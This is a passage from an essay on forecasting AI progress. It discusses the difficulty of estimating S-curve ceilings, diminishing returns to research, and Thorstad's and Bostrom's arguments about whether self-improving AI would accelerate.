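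Alexander argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either explain what will cause it or accept the default. He doesn't claim that the rule is better than a good model.

#### A ceiling that early data can't show

Fitting an S-curve to early data may not reveal its ceiling. Three perfect measurements would determine all three parameters of a logistic curve, including the ceiling, but real measurements contain errors. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that measurement error is only part of the problem, because many S-curves aren't logistic and whatever eventually slows them may have no effect at first.

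Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, make this precise. They write growth as

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

where k is the starting growth rate and H is a brake that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling L. In a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L, so the brake starts working at once, though weakly. But H could also stay at exactly 1 until y reaches half of L and only then begin to fall. Growth is perfectly exponential up to that point, and even an infinite number of perfect measurements would reveal nothing about the ceiling.

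New products may spread this way if enthusiasts buy them first for reasons other people don't share. So a close exponential fit is no evidence that the ceiling is far away. Ge and colleagues note that METR's first exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithms of its time horizons. A curve about to flatten could have fitted just as well.

Forecasts made too early tend to place the midpoint or peak too soon. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Oil forecasters made a similar mistake. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI had its midpoint five months before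 their last data point.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the error in estimating the ceiling by generating thousands of artificial S-curves with known ceilings and 50 data points each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the rise. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout.

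Another common fitting method had a better median estimate, 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times that ceiling. These tests used curves that were S-shaped. Real forecasters also have to guess the shape, so their problem is harder. The tests concern the spread of technologies rather than their performance, but the difficulty of estimating a ceiling is mathematical, so it applies to both.

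More data on other technologies can make the forecasts' stated uncertainty more realistic, though it doesn't make the forecasts much more precise. Wagenvoort and colleagues used 120 historical growth curves to forecast solar power in 2050. Their 90% range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36.

Some trends have limits known independently of the curve, which are stronger evidence for a future plateau than a slight bend in recent data. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and spending on AI chips can't exceed the world's output. However, such limits usually give only the latest possible date for the plateau.

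### Do ideas get harder to find?

Diminishing returns to research could explain why the larger curve flattens. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose results Thorstad reports, compared progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. To keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, the chip industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold. The rate of progress per unit of effort therefore halved about every ten years.

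Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and adds two examples from other studies. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

One reply to the evidence of diminishing returns is that a new paradigm opens up a fresh set of easier discoveries, as in Holton's account of physics. The chip figures can't test this, because they all come from the era of integrated circuits. Figures for a whole economy can, because they include every new field, and they also show diminishing returns. New paradigms seem to have slowed the decline in returns without preventing it.

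Another reply is that diminishing returns can be mild. In the research equation used for economic growth, steady progress requires research effort to grow β times as fast as technology. Chip research effort grew at a continuous rate of about 6.7% a year and transistor counts at about 35%, so β was about 0.19. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore required only 14% more research to keep up the pace. The estimate of 3.1 for the American economy, which Roodman cites, also comes from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each doubling of technology requires 8.6 times as much research.

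This difference could decide whether AI that improves itself speeds up. Suppose machines do all the research, and the amount they do is proportional to their capability A. Then

dA/dt = cA^(2−β)

When β is 0.19, the exponent is 1.81 and growth is hyperbolic. When β is 3.1, the exponent is −1.1 and each improvement makes the next one slower, unless a growing economy also pays for many more machines. Ideas become harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether better machines add research effort faster than the problems get harder.

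#### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad's target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people, through a long period of accelerating growth. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single slow step can hold back the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
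- Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

A slow step limits the total gain, just as tasks that resist automation limit gains in the economy. But even a tenfold gain in AI research would matter, and developers would have a strong reason to work on the slow step next. Similarly, physical limits rule out endless growth, but they don't imply that growth must stop near the human level.

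Thorstad also examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom writes

rate of change in intelligence = design effort / recalcitrance

where recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that capability doubles every 18 months at constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. Recalcitrance must then have been falling in proportion to capability. If the system later does its own design work, with effort proportional to its intelligence, growth becomes hyperbolic.

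Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since chip research grew 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. He is right about effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the chip data. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold over the same period, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. His conclusion also depends on his fifth reason, that a millionfold gain in hardware is a much smaller gain in intelligence.

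He supports this with work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. But some of the scales used to measure these gains, including chess ratings, are logarithmic, so a linear rise on them can also count as exponential progress.

Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate, at least for software tasks. It has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The time horizon has grown less than proportionally to computing power, as he expected, but far more than the linear gains he described. Better methods also contributed,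 so computing power alone would have produced less growth.

No scale shows how much useful research a more capable machine can do. A model with twice the time horizon might double a laboratory's progress or barely change it, depending on how much of the work still has to wait for people, experiments and new chips. Thorstad says advocates must show that rapid growth continues while AI improves by several orders of magnitude, not just at one favourable moment. METR's evidence from Anthropic covers about a year at roughly twice the previous pace, which falls well short of that standard.
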